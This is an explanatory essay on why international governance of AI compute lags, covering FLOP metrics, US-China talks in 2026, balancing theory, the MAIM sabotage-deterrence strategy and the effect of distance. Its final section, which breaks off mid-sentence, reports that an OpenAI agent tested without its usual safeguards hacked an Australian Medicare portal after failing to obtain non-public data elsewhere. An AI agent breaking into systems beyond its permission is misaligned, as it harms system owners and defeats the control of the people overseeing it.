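# Why international governance of advanced AI compute is slow to emerge

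## AI compute and what states have agreed about it

International governance of AI compute means joint rules by which several states oversee or limit artificial intelligence through the chips it runs on. "Compute" refers both to the processing power that trains and runs AI systems and to the chips that supply it. The most capable systems need tens of thousands of specialised chips working together, and very few firms can make them, so a government that can count or withhold these chips has a means of control that it lacks over software. Researchers have therefore proposed capping the size of AI projects, registering chips and inspecting data centres. As of early December 2026, no known agreement commits the United States and China to any of these measures. Possible explanations include the way states judge threats, the tendency for distant and uncertain dangers to seem less urgent, and distrust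 between rivals. Another is the concentration of chip supply, which makes joint control practicable but also gives the country that controls the supply a reason to act alone.

### Chips, data centres and FLOP

A current AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. This takes billions of calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. They are largely independent of one another, so a chip that does many simple calculations at once suits them far better than a laptop's general-purpose processor. Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units, which engineers first designed to draw images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the present era of AI to about 2010–2012, when researchers began to train models on these units. A data centre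 houses thousands of chips, supplies them with electricity and cooling, and links them by a fast network so that they can work on a single job.

Developers train a model by passing an enormous body of text or images through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. Once the model is in service, the weights normally stay fixed, and each use of it (called "inference") is a small, separate job. An operator can run many copies of one model across several buildings or countries. A large training run is much harder to distribute because the chips must constantly exchange results.

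Engineers measure a training run by the arithmetic it takes. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication, and the size of a run is its total number of FLOP. (The speed of a chip is a different quantity, FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse.) For language models a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The six comes from counting operations per weight and token: two to compute the model's output, and about four more to work out how each weight should change. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text would therefore need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a real training run might achieve 40 per cent.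 A single H100 would need about 500 years for this job. Ten thousand of them would need eighteen days.

Running the same model takes about 2 × N operations per token, or 140 billion, a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. But total inference compute overtakes training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, here 45 trillion, and a popular service can pass that mark. This matters for regulation because lawmakers have mostly written rules around training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" and applies special duties. The model in the example would fall a little short of that threshold, however many people later used it.

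### Why chips look governable

The standard case for governing AI through chips comes from Sastry, Heim and seventeen co-authors, who worked at OpenAI, several universities and research institutes. AI has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, but compute depends on chips, which are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that follow from this or accompany it, and later writing on compute governance starts from their list.

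Compute is detectable because a large project needs thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of power. It is excludable because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas a file is hard to recall once it is on the internet. It is quantifiable because chips and operations can be counted, reported and checked. Its supply is also concentrated, with a few firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The paper argues that governments can use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules against reckless projects. Its examples include an international register of AI chips and physical limits on how many chips a user can link together.

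The same paper contains the main reservations about governing AI through compute. Better algorithms get more capability from the same chips, so a fixed limit on compute becomes less restrictive over time. Some specialised systems, including military ones, may be dangerous without using much compute. Controls can expose commercial secrets and private data, and they give buyers a motive to smuggle chips, evade the rules or build a separate supply chain.

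The properties that make compute attractive to treaty-writers also give some states an alternative to a treaty. When only a few firms make the chips, one well-placed government can block sales by itself. Counting the chips that a rival already owns is harder to do alone. Satellites may pick out a large building that draws a lot of power, but an exact inventory, or a record of what the chips computed, usually requires the owner's cooperation.

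### What would count as an agreement

Rules on AI chips fall into three kinds: domestic regulation, national export controls and international governance. Domestic regulation binds firms that operate in a state's own market. National export controls forbid or license the sale of listed goods abroad, and they affect foreign buyers without their governments' consent. International governance here means rules that bind several states, cover chips or their use, and include both the United States and China. American and Chinese firms make the world's most powerful models, with the Chinese ones slightly behind, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. An agreement without those two countries would therefore not cover the leading systems.

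Some important laws on AI and chips do not amount to an agreement on compute between the United States and China. The EU's AI Act applies in 27 states and uses training compute, measured in FLOP, as one of its criteria, but neither the United States nor China is part of it. US export rules cover chips in detail but bind no other government. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The United States signed it but China did not, and it contains no rule on chips.

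Wider multilateral efforts have produced even less on compute. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that advanced AI could cause serious harm, but the declaration set no limits. Companies made voluntary safety promises at the Seoul summit in 2024, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement at the Paris summit in February 2025. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on its governance. Both are meant to inform and discuss, and neither has authority over chips.

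### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

The two leading powers, the United States and China, have also discussed AI directly. They met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI came up again at Donald Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the strongest models from "non-state bad actors" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In the same interview, he said it was "of utmost importance" that America keep its lead, and suggested that this lead was why Beijing wanted to talk. It is uncertain what the summit settled. Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two countries agreed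 in May to launch new talks on AI safety, but The Straits Times reported that they discussed an official dialogue without formalising it.

On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent announced afterwards that a dialogue now existed and said that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that might threaten national security. Twelve days before the meeting, three American agencies had accused six Chinese firms of copying the outputs of American models, a charge that Beijing called groundless. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought the proposal's modest scope was an advantage, since an alert system needs only a shared sense of vulnerability and can be set up before the two sides trust each other. Others The Straits Times consulted were less optimistic. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expected an alert system to do little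 to slow the competition. The newspaper also noted that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and late on 25 September the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is to meet next by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant a message or what each side would have to disclose. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two results the next day but used the term "artificial intelligence". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term, and the White House presented it as agreed between the two sides. According to *Пекин коментира американските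 изявления относно бъдещето на изкуствения интелект*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, China's foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording.

The more important difference is where each government wants the talks to lead. The Chinese commerce ministry placed the dialogue inside the existing trade consultations, led by He and Bessent, and counted a first session as already held, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The same negotiators therefore handle AI, tariffs and farm purchases. The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman also called the talks an "important pathway" for global governance and said that the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump's position is close to the opposite. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on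 human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the agenda on 10 November, in remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between them. Exchanging testing methods would be useful, and it is the most technical item either government has publicly described. But it concerns models, and leaves each side to decide how many chips it has and how it uses them.

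On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including remote access, which means renting chips in other countries over a network. Two Chinese ministries objected. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific summit, and the two governments described the result differently. Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the Chinese version, which Global Times (2026) took from Xinhua, Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign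 ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. Trump went further than Bessent and spoke of "joint guardrails", without saying what they were (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

VOA reports that no written statement after the talks contained the Shenzhen understanding on human control of military AI. Centrum.cz points out that Washington has not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has described how the understanding would work in practice. If the American version is accurate, the understanding extends to subjects the 2024 nuclear pledge did not cover, but it is about as hard to check.

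A fourth meeting this year is due at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). There is little public sign that chips are on the agenda. The subjects of a recent joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders, as listed in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), include nuclear risk reduction but not AI. The same article describes American and Chinese officers meeting in November to reduce the danger of unsafe encounters at sea, so the two governments can discuss military risk in practical detail when they choose to.

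The talks of 2026 clearly meet one of the three tests, since both of the necessary states take part. They are weak on obligation, because the two governments have promised to meet, keep a line open and, if Bessent is right, keep a human involved in major military action. They have made no public agreement on chips. The only new chip rule among these events was one that Washington imposed alone, three days before Shenzhen.

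### Slow by what measure

Whether this diplomacy is slow depends on what it is compared with. In the half-year between the Beijing summit in May and the Shenzhen meeting in November, diplomats went from discussing a dialogue to holding one. The length of task that leading AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, has been doubling within months.

Earlier arms control agreements also took a decade or more. Armies first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915. States agreed to ban its use in war ten years later, but did not open a convention with thorough inspections for signature until 1993. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came 23 years after Hiroshima. ChatGPT, which brought the current generation of AI to wide public attention, is four years old, and Sastry and colleagues published their case for governing compute less than three years ago.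 By the standard of arms control, the absence of a chip agreement is unremarkable. It looks slow to people who expect the danger to grow as fast as AI capabilities and doubt that governments will have another decade to respond.

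## Balancing against a threat, and why states put it off

A government that fears another state's growing strength can build up its own or look for allies. Scholars of international relations call both responses balancing. Internal balancing means raising money, arms and industrial capacity at home, so that the state doesn't have to rely on allies. External balancing means allying with other states that fear the same power, which requires less spending but works only if the allies keep their promises. If advanced AI could make one country dominant, how states have balanced in the past offers a rough standard for judging whether other governments have been slow to respond.

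Realists, who explain relations between states by the lack of any authority above them, expect states to normally balance against a dangerous concentration of power. Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) quotes Kenneth Waltz as a leading proponent of this view. Waltz wrote that in international politics "success leads to failure", meaning that a state that gathers too much power provokes others to oppose it.

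### Balancing and its alternatives

A state can also side with the stronger or more threatening power, which is called bandwagoning. Some weak states do this because they have no hope of resisting. Schweller's article drew attention to another motive, gain. Stalin's pact with Hitler in 1939, for example, gave the Soviet Union not only time but also eastern Poland.

A buck-passing state recognises that a rival is dangerous but leaves another state to stop it. This is easier when several strong states face the same rival than when there are only two great powers. Governments that trust their defences are also tempted to pass the buck, because they expect to have time to act if the state confronting the rival fails. In the 1930s Britain relied heavily on the French army to hold Germany on land, while Stalin hoped that Germany and the western powers would exhaust each other.

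States can act together against a shared hazard without having a common adversary. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut back the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, because the damage would reach all of them. An American-Chinese cap on compute could be similar if both governments feared losing control of AI systems. If each mainly feared the other, the cap would be arms control, in which states limit their means of harming each other but remain rivals.

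A state that balances against a rival's AI wants more compute for itself and less for the rival, and it may see a shared limit on compute as a handicap. Balancing theory can therefore explain a rush to build data centres much more easily than it can explain a treaty.

### What makes a state threatening

The American political scientist Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats rather than strength alone, and that how threatening a state is depends on its aggregate power, geographic proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions.

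Aggregate power is a state's total stock of people, industry, wealth and arms. Britain funded repeated coalitions against Napoleon partly because a single ruler of the Continent could eventually have built a larger navy than Britain's. Proximity helps explain why western Europeans after 1945 worried more about the Soviet army in Germany than about the richer United States across an ocean. Offensive capability is the power to attack rather than to resist attack. When Germany began to build a large battle fleet in 1898, Britain settled its old quarrels with France and then Russia. Governments can change their minds faster over a rival's intentions than over any of these factors. Hitler's occupation of Prague in March 1939 gave Germany the Czechoslovak army's weapons and large arms works, but it also convinced the British government that he would not stop, and Britain guaranteed Poland within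 weeks.

The Cold War is good evidence for Walt's theory that states balance against threats, over the older theory that they balance against power alone. He calculated that the American alliance exceeded the Soviet Union and its allies in capability "by a considerable margin". If the older theory were right, more states should have joined the weaker Soviet side. Those that joined the United States did so because the Soviet Union seemed more threatening.

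Walt concluded that balancing is far more common than bandwagoning, but he did not claim that it is quick. German unification in 1871 created the strongest land power in Europe, with a large army and a recent record of winning wars, yet the opposing coalition took decades to form. Walt dates the alliance between France and Russia to 1892, 21 years after unification, and the Anglo-Russian entente to 1907, 36 years after. Germany's leaders had thought both alignments impossible and did much to bring them about.

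The four sources of threat apply unevenly to AI. A lead in AI can raise a country's economic output, and so its aggregate power, and can add to its offensive capability, most obviously in hacking. Distance matters less to an attack over a network than to an invasion. Intentions are especially hard to judge because the same data centre can be used for commercial and military work. Beijing does have some evidence of American intentions, such as Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark in May that keeping America's lead was of the utmost importance.

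### Why threatened states hold back

Many states have failed to balance when, in retrospect, they clearly should have. Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, called this underbalancing, which occurs when a state fails to recognise a dangerous threat, chooses not to react, or reacts in "paltry and imprudent ways". His 2006 book added the conditions that the aggressor cannot be appeased and that the state's own efforts are essential to stopping it.

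Schweller traces underbalancing to four domestic political variables: elite consensus, elite cohesion, social cohesion and the vulnerability of the government. Elite consensus is agreement among leaders about what the threat is and what to do about it. France lacked it in the 1930s. Luke Herrington's review of Schweller's book for E-International Relations describes three French camps. One thought Hitler was posturing. Another thought only the threat of war would check him. A third agreed that he was dangerous but would have given up eastern Europe to keep the peace in the west.

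Elite cohesion concerns whether a country's leaders can work together. Between 1877 and 1898, French republicans resisted military spending because a stronger army might help the Church and the royalists regain power. Once those opponents had lost their influence and the economy was growing quickly, France balanced against Germany much more consistently.

Low social cohesion weakens a state by dividing the population it must tax and recruit. Schweller's example is South America in the 1860s, where the much larger but divided states of Brazil and Argentina did too little about Paraguay until it attacked them. In a second review for E-International Relations, R. McKay Stangler considers the chapter on this war the book's weakest because the theory fits the war imperfectly.

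A vulnerable government avoids making demands that might cause it to lose power. Britain in the 1930s was a mild case, because the government did not face revolution. But the Depression had made voters want social spending, and ministers put stability at home ahead of rearmament. They strengthened the air force and anti-aircraft defences against bombing and avoided a military commitment on the Continent.

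According to Stangler, Schweller holds that two of these variables, elite consensus and elite cohesion, mainly affect a state's willingness to balance, while the other two, social cohesion and the government's security, affect its ability to raise the resources. The United States and China have found enormous resources for chips and data centres, so disagreement among their leaders is a better explanation than inability for anything they have failed to do.

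*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a division in the American debate that resembles the French one. One group wants no restrictions on AI developers or on chip sales. Another wants a voluntary halt when systems become dangerous. A third wants a government project, modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb, to win a monopoly on the most advanced AI. These groups disagree about the source of the danger as well as the remedy, so a government that listened to all of them would have trouble choosing a consistent policy.

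Schweller's idea of underbalancing is hard to apply to AI. Stangler objects that underbalancing is easy to diagnose in hindsight, and doubts that Schweller ever overcomes the problem. British leaders in 1936, for example, did not know that Hitler could not be appeased. Underbalancing by definition involves a dangerous aggressor, so the term applies to AI only if the danger is real and comes from a state that will not compromise. Both points are disputed, and anyone who cites the lack of a strong response as proof of underbalancing is assuming them.

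### The balancing puzzle

People who find the response to AI surprisingly weak are often relying on an argument like this:

1. States balance against threats to their survival.
2. A rival's advanced AI is such a threat.
3. States have the means to balance against it.
4. So states should be balancing against it.

The conclusion follows if "states" refers to the same states throughout. But each premise needs qualifying.

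States tend to balance against threats to their survival. Walt's evidence supports this claim, though Schweller's cases limit how far it applies. The 1930s fit the theory particularly badly, since several eastern European governments aligned themselves with Germany, and the Soviet Union signed a pact with it. The claim also doesn't specify how soon states will balance. A state that does so after twenty years still confirms it, but that delay would not reassure someone who expects AI to transform military power in five.

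Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's AI threatens other states' survival if it is a superintelligence, which they define as an AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If the rival loses control of it, every state is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate the others. For example, a superintelligence might speed up military research enough to find a way of locating every nuclear submarine, and other states could then no longer be sure of being able to retaliate. Superintelligence might also arrive suddenly. If AI systems took over AI research and made it ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

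One objection is that governments are not putting off a response to a mortal threat, because the threat would come from a future system and they do not yet face it. No publicly known AI system can stop a country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea from retaliating against a nuclear attack. Today's models can help people break into computers, which adds seriously to offensive capability but does not by itself endanger a great power's survival.

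Defenders of the premise can say that proof would come too late. A chip factory takes years to build, and a state that waited until its rival had pulled ahead might never catch up. I doubt that either side could settle this from the history of balancing, but the reply does show that the case for acting now depends on a forecast, whereas Britain in 1898 could count German battleships.

The risk of losing control of AI fits balancing theory badly, because in Walt's theory states fear what another government may do on purpose. A state that expands its own AI programme gets no protection from a rival's accident, and could cause a second one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to make governments reckless. Officials who fear falling behind might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would tolerate only a three-in-a-million chance that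 the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

Most countries have little ability to balance against a rival's AI compute in the short run. To balance, a government can make chips, build data centres, pool its resources with allies or try to deny chips to the rival. China can attempt most of this. A middle power balancing against the United States would probably have to use American-designed chips, which Washington could stop selling.

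These corrections resolve much of the puzzle. The United States and China treat each other's AI as a threat, both have the means to respond, and both are responding by building their own. Other states' weak reaction and the lack of a joint limit on compute still need explaining, although balancing theory gave no reason to expect such a limit.

### What states are doing

China's drive to make its own chips is the clearest case of internal balancing. Beijing set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014 and gave its third phase 344 billion yuan, about 47 billion dollars, in 2024. The fund predates the broad American chip controls of October 2022, so fear of an American lead in AI cannot have been its only motive. China also wanted to import less and move into a more profitable business. The controls added a stronger reason by showing that Washington would use its position in the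 supply chain. The effort is now plainly directed against American power, and each new restriction makes it easier to justify in Beijing.

The United Arab Emirates has taken a different course. In May 2025, it and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would run on American chips and have a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirati motive looks like the one in Schweller's 1994 article, where a smaller state joins the side that seems to be winning and expects a share of the gains. There is little sign that the Emirati government sees American AI as a threat, so this does not look like bandwagoning out of fear.

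Japan also buys American chips, but it regards China as a military danger, and in 2023 it introduced its own restrictions on exports of chipmaking tools. Its purchases strengthen an alliance and count as external balancing against China, since the classification depends more on whom the buyer fears than on what it buys. Some other American allies worry about Chinese AI but rely on the United States to stay ahead of it, which can be called buck-passing or, more favourably, a division of labour.

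None of these buyers is balancing against the United States. Schweller's explanation, which Herrington quotes, is that weaker states may leave a dominant power unopposed because they cannot match it and believe that their own well-being depends on that power's well-being. Herrington objects that balancing is supposed to prevent a state from becoming so dominant. The objection has some force for AI, because countries that wait until one state is far ahead may then find good reasons not to resist.

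"Sovereign AI" programmes are at best a weak form of internal balancing, because they address the risk of being cut off by anyone rather than the threat from a particular enemy. Governments pay for data centres and models at home so that hospitals, ministries and armies need not rely entirely on foreign firms. India approved a programme worth about 1.25 billion dollars in March 2024, and in February 2025 the European Union announced a 20-billion-euro fund for very large AI facilities. Such programmes give a country some protection if a foreign cloud company withdraws its service, but most still need imported chips, so the country continues to depend on foreign suppliers further up the supply chain.

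Other states try to keep good relations with both leaders. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls them "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with real technical capacity and some freedom to choose partners. She studies South Korea, Singapore and India, and distinguishes three strategies. Delay and hedging means postponing commitments to keep access to both technological systems. Selective alignment means working with one power in some areas without joining its camp. Normative intermediation means helping to translate between rival sets of rules, for instance through certificates or audits that both sides might trust.

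Tran considers delay reasonable because a government does not know whose technology or rules will prevail, and an early choice could leave it with incompatible equipment or an offended trading partner. This hedging is not balancing, since it opposes nobody, but it preserves the option of balancing later. Tran also thinks hedging is becoming harder to sustain as the two powers compete for partners.

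More hopefully, she argues that middle powers can become brokers because the United States and China cannot reliably check each other's AI. The two governments do need a way to check, but the talks of 2026 offer little evidence that they want brokers to provide it. They set up their incident channel and their dialogue between themselves. A neutral certifier would become useful once they had agreed on something for it to certify.

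### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that great powers would restrain one another without a treaty. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. They argued that if a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival controlled it, the state will try to disable the project before it succeeds.

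*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state could fairly easily sabotage a rival's AI project, through espionage, covert interference, open cyberattack or, in the extreme, physical attack. Protecting a project is much harder. The paper estimates that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff. A government that understood this would expect to lose any project that alarmed its rivals enough, and so would not attempt a bid for dominance. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It argues that MAIM already describes the position of the leading powers and can work without long negotiations, as long as states recognise the facts.

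*Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. It relies instead on the threat of sabotage, which is meant to enforce restraint. If the paper is right, the absence of a compute treaty matters less than it seems to.

One difficulty is that a state can deter a project only if it can tell that the project has crossed a line. Missile silos and nuclear tests are hard to hide, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous system or serving customers. An advance in algorithms may produce no visible sign. The state could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

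Hendrycks and colleagues consider most AI companies easy to spy on. They also argue that the threat of sabotage gives each state leverage to demand inspections, which the other would accept to protect its ordinary AI services. They suggest that AI systems could carry out inspections and report only whether a site was complying, without revealing its secrets, though they describe this as speculative.

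The answer about spying is hard to reconcile with another part of the strategy, which calls for states to improve AI developers' security to keep dangerous models from terrorists. Better security would also keep out the foreign intelligence services on which deterrence relies. The answer about inspections is more convincing, but it brings back much of what MAIM was supposed to avoid, because rivals would have to agree on which sites to open, what inspectors could see and what counted as a dangerous project.

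The arrangement may also be unstable. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, so a state that can survive a first strike has no need to hurry. MAIM requires a state to act before its rival finishes the project, which rewards acting early and on incomplete information. Sabotage may only delay the project, and the victim may retaliate. If a government mistakes a successful covert attack for a technical fault, it learns nothing about its rival's resolve and has no reason to be deterred next time.

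"Superintelligence Strategy" accepts that the standoff would need maintenance. It recommends that governments make clear which actions would bring which responses, put large data centres far from cities, and prefer cyber operations to physical force. It also proposes formal understandings not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, and cites the unarmed observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent for mutual inspection. These measures would lower the risk of a misunderstanding, but they do not remove the incentive to strike first. The precedents are also not fully reassuring, because the United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 and Open Skies in 2020, and Russia left Open Skies in 2021.

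So far the public record neither confirms nor refutes the prediction. A lack of known attacks on leading AI projects could mean that deterrence has worked, that governments see no project as dangerous enough to attack, or that sabotage has stayed secret. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 could help prevent the misreadings the paper warns about if it covers suspected sabotage, but neither government has said publicly whether it does.

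## Physical distance and the sense of threat

Most governments have done little to check American or Chinese AI, and distance may be part of the reason. Walt lists proximity as one of four sources of threat, and the United States, the leading developer of AI, is an ocean away from most of the states that might fear it. Armies are hard to move and supply over long distances, so states have usually had good reason to worry more about their neighbours. It is less clear that this reasoning applies to AI, because software crosses borders easily, even though chip factories stay in place.

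### The loss-of-strength gradient

The economist Kenneth Boulding gave the military effect of distance a simple form in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). A state that fights far from home has to spend part of its strength on transport, supplies and guarding the route, so less of it reaches the battlefield. Boulding called the rate of this decline the loss-of-strength gradient. If the decline is steady, then

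S(d) = H − r × d

where S(d) is the strength a state can use at distance d, H its strength at home, and r the strength it loses per unit of distance. Where the formula gives a number below zero, the state has no usable strength.

Suppose that the capitals of two rivals, A and B, are 1,000 kilometres apart. A has a home strength of 100 and B of 70, and each loses 5 units per 100 kilometres. Their strengths are equal at the distance x from A's capital where

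100 − 0.05x = 70 − 0.05(1,000 − x)

which gives x = 800. Both sides have a strength of 60 there. A is stronger everywhere on its own side of that point, and B is stronger in the last 200 kilometres before its capital. If A's army marched the whole way it would arrive with a strength of 50 and meet a defender with 70, so B is safe at home although it is the weaker state.

Better transport or longer-range weapons reduce the loss rate, and B's safety shrinks with it:

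| Loss per 100 km | Point of equal strength, from A's capital | A's strength at B's capital (B has 70) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 800 km | 50 |
| 4 | 875 km | 60 |
| 3 | 1,000 km | 70 |
| 1 | none | 90 |
| 0 | none | 100 |

The critical rate is the difference in home strength divided by the distance between the capitals, here 3 units per 100 kilometres. Below that rate, A is stronger at every point between the capitals. As the rate nears zero, the balance comes to depend only on home strength. Two equally strong rivals would then be evenly matched everywhere, including in each other's capitals.

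A state can also shorten the distance by keeping troops and supplies at bases abroad. Boulding thought that aircraft, missiles and cheap transport were making the gradient less important. Kieran Webb disagreed in a 2007 article, arguing that transport had not become permanently easy and that air power had not replaced ground forces stationed near the fighting. How quickly strength declines with distance depends on the kind of force. Statistical research summarised in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, found that navies project power further from home, and that countries with bigger navies have disproportionate political influence abroad.

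The formula describes what a state can do at a distance. Other governments' fears match that ability only if they judge the loss rate roughly correctly.

### Oceans and sea powers

John Mearsheimer, an American realist, argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that armies are the dominant form of military power and that large bodies of water severely limit what they can do, which he called the "stopping power of water". An invader must carry its troops and equipment by ship, land them against resistance and keep them supplied. Mearsheimer therefore thought that a great power could at best dominate its own region. According to *Offensive Realism*, a review in the magazine America, he argued that after gaining control of the Western Hemisphere, the United States did not seek conquests in Europe or Asia because it would have had to send armies across two oceans.

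Mearsheimer claims that oceans make conquest difficult. Critics object that water did not protect the people of Tokyo or Hiroshima in 1945, which is true but doesn't contradict him, because an ocean can make a country very hard to occupy even if its cities can still be bombed. By the time Japan surrendered, American bombers had destroyed much of its urban area, but no American army had landed on its main islands.

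Mearsheimer also allowed one exception, which Snyder (2002) sets out in *Mearsheimer's World*. A state could dominate the globe if it had clear nuclear superiority, so that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a superintelligence might give a state this superiority by finding all of its rivals' nuclear submarines. If they are right, distance would not protect states from a rival with such an AI, even under Mearsheimer's theory.

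The best historical evidence on how states react to distant powers comes from *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010). It compares five centuries of great-power alliances in Europe, where the leading state was the strongest land power, with those in the global maritime system, where the leader was the strongest sea power. For each setting, it uses regressions to test whether a greater concentration of power led other great powers to form more and larger coalitions against the leader.

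In Europe, great powers often allied against a state that threatened to dominate. They did so much less at sea, where opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller as power became more concentrated. Great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson are not puzzled that no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War, because great powers had not always balanced against the strongest state.

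Levy and Thompson's explanation starts from what land powers and sea powers can each take from other states. A large army can cross a border, seize land and depose a government. Sea powers have smaller armies and mostly want trade. Other states may resent a sea power's hold on markets, but Levy and Thompson argue that this resentment is mild compared with the fear of invasion. They quote the writer Norman Angell, who argued in 1915 that the world feared German militarism more than British naval power because only militarism encroached on social and political freedom. A sea power can also be a useful ally, offering help against a threatening neighbour, access to its economy, or a share of the gains from a war it is likely to win.

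Britain is a difficult case for explaining these findings by distance. The Channel is only about 33 kilometres wide at its narrowest, yet continental states mostly chose not to oppose Britain when it was the leading sea power. Its small army and lack of interest in ruling the Continent reassured them.

A strong army nearby does not always produce a coalition either. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), Levy and Thompson reported that great powers had balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. The 2010 study concerns alliances between great powers, so it offers little evidence about small states or about a state that responds by arming itself.

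### The case that distance delays a response to AI

This work suggests one reason other governments are calm about American AI. States fear armies that can reach them, and have usually tolerated a leading power that is overseas and deals mainly in trade. For most of the world, the United States is such a power. Its AI reaches other countries as chips, cloud services and subscriptions, and their governments see it as a supplier. They may dislike the prices or the dependence, but they don't see either as a military threat, so they put off any serious attempt to limit American compute.

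The argument has some force. Many governments do treat AI as a matter of industry and trade, and the Emirati decision to host American chips resembles an alliance with a leading sea power for a share of the gains. But the commercial character of American AI may explain these responses more than distance does. Canada and Mexico border the United States, so if nearness drove the fear of AI, they should be among the countries keenest to limit American compute, and there is little sign that they are.

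The reassurance also depends on the AI leader being unable to interfere in other states' affairs without sending an army. Software weakens that assumption. A message from California reaches Australia in about a tenth of a second, and an attack over a network takes little more effort at 12,000 kilometres than at 12. In Boulding's terms, the loss of strength over distance is close to zero, though passwords, well-maintained systems and alert staff still weaken attacks. Network attacks also can't hold territory, so software has helped states harm one another at a distance much more than it has helped them conquer.

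### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called the break-in possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site.

The fullest account comes from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the safeguards it usually applies to its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to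 a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

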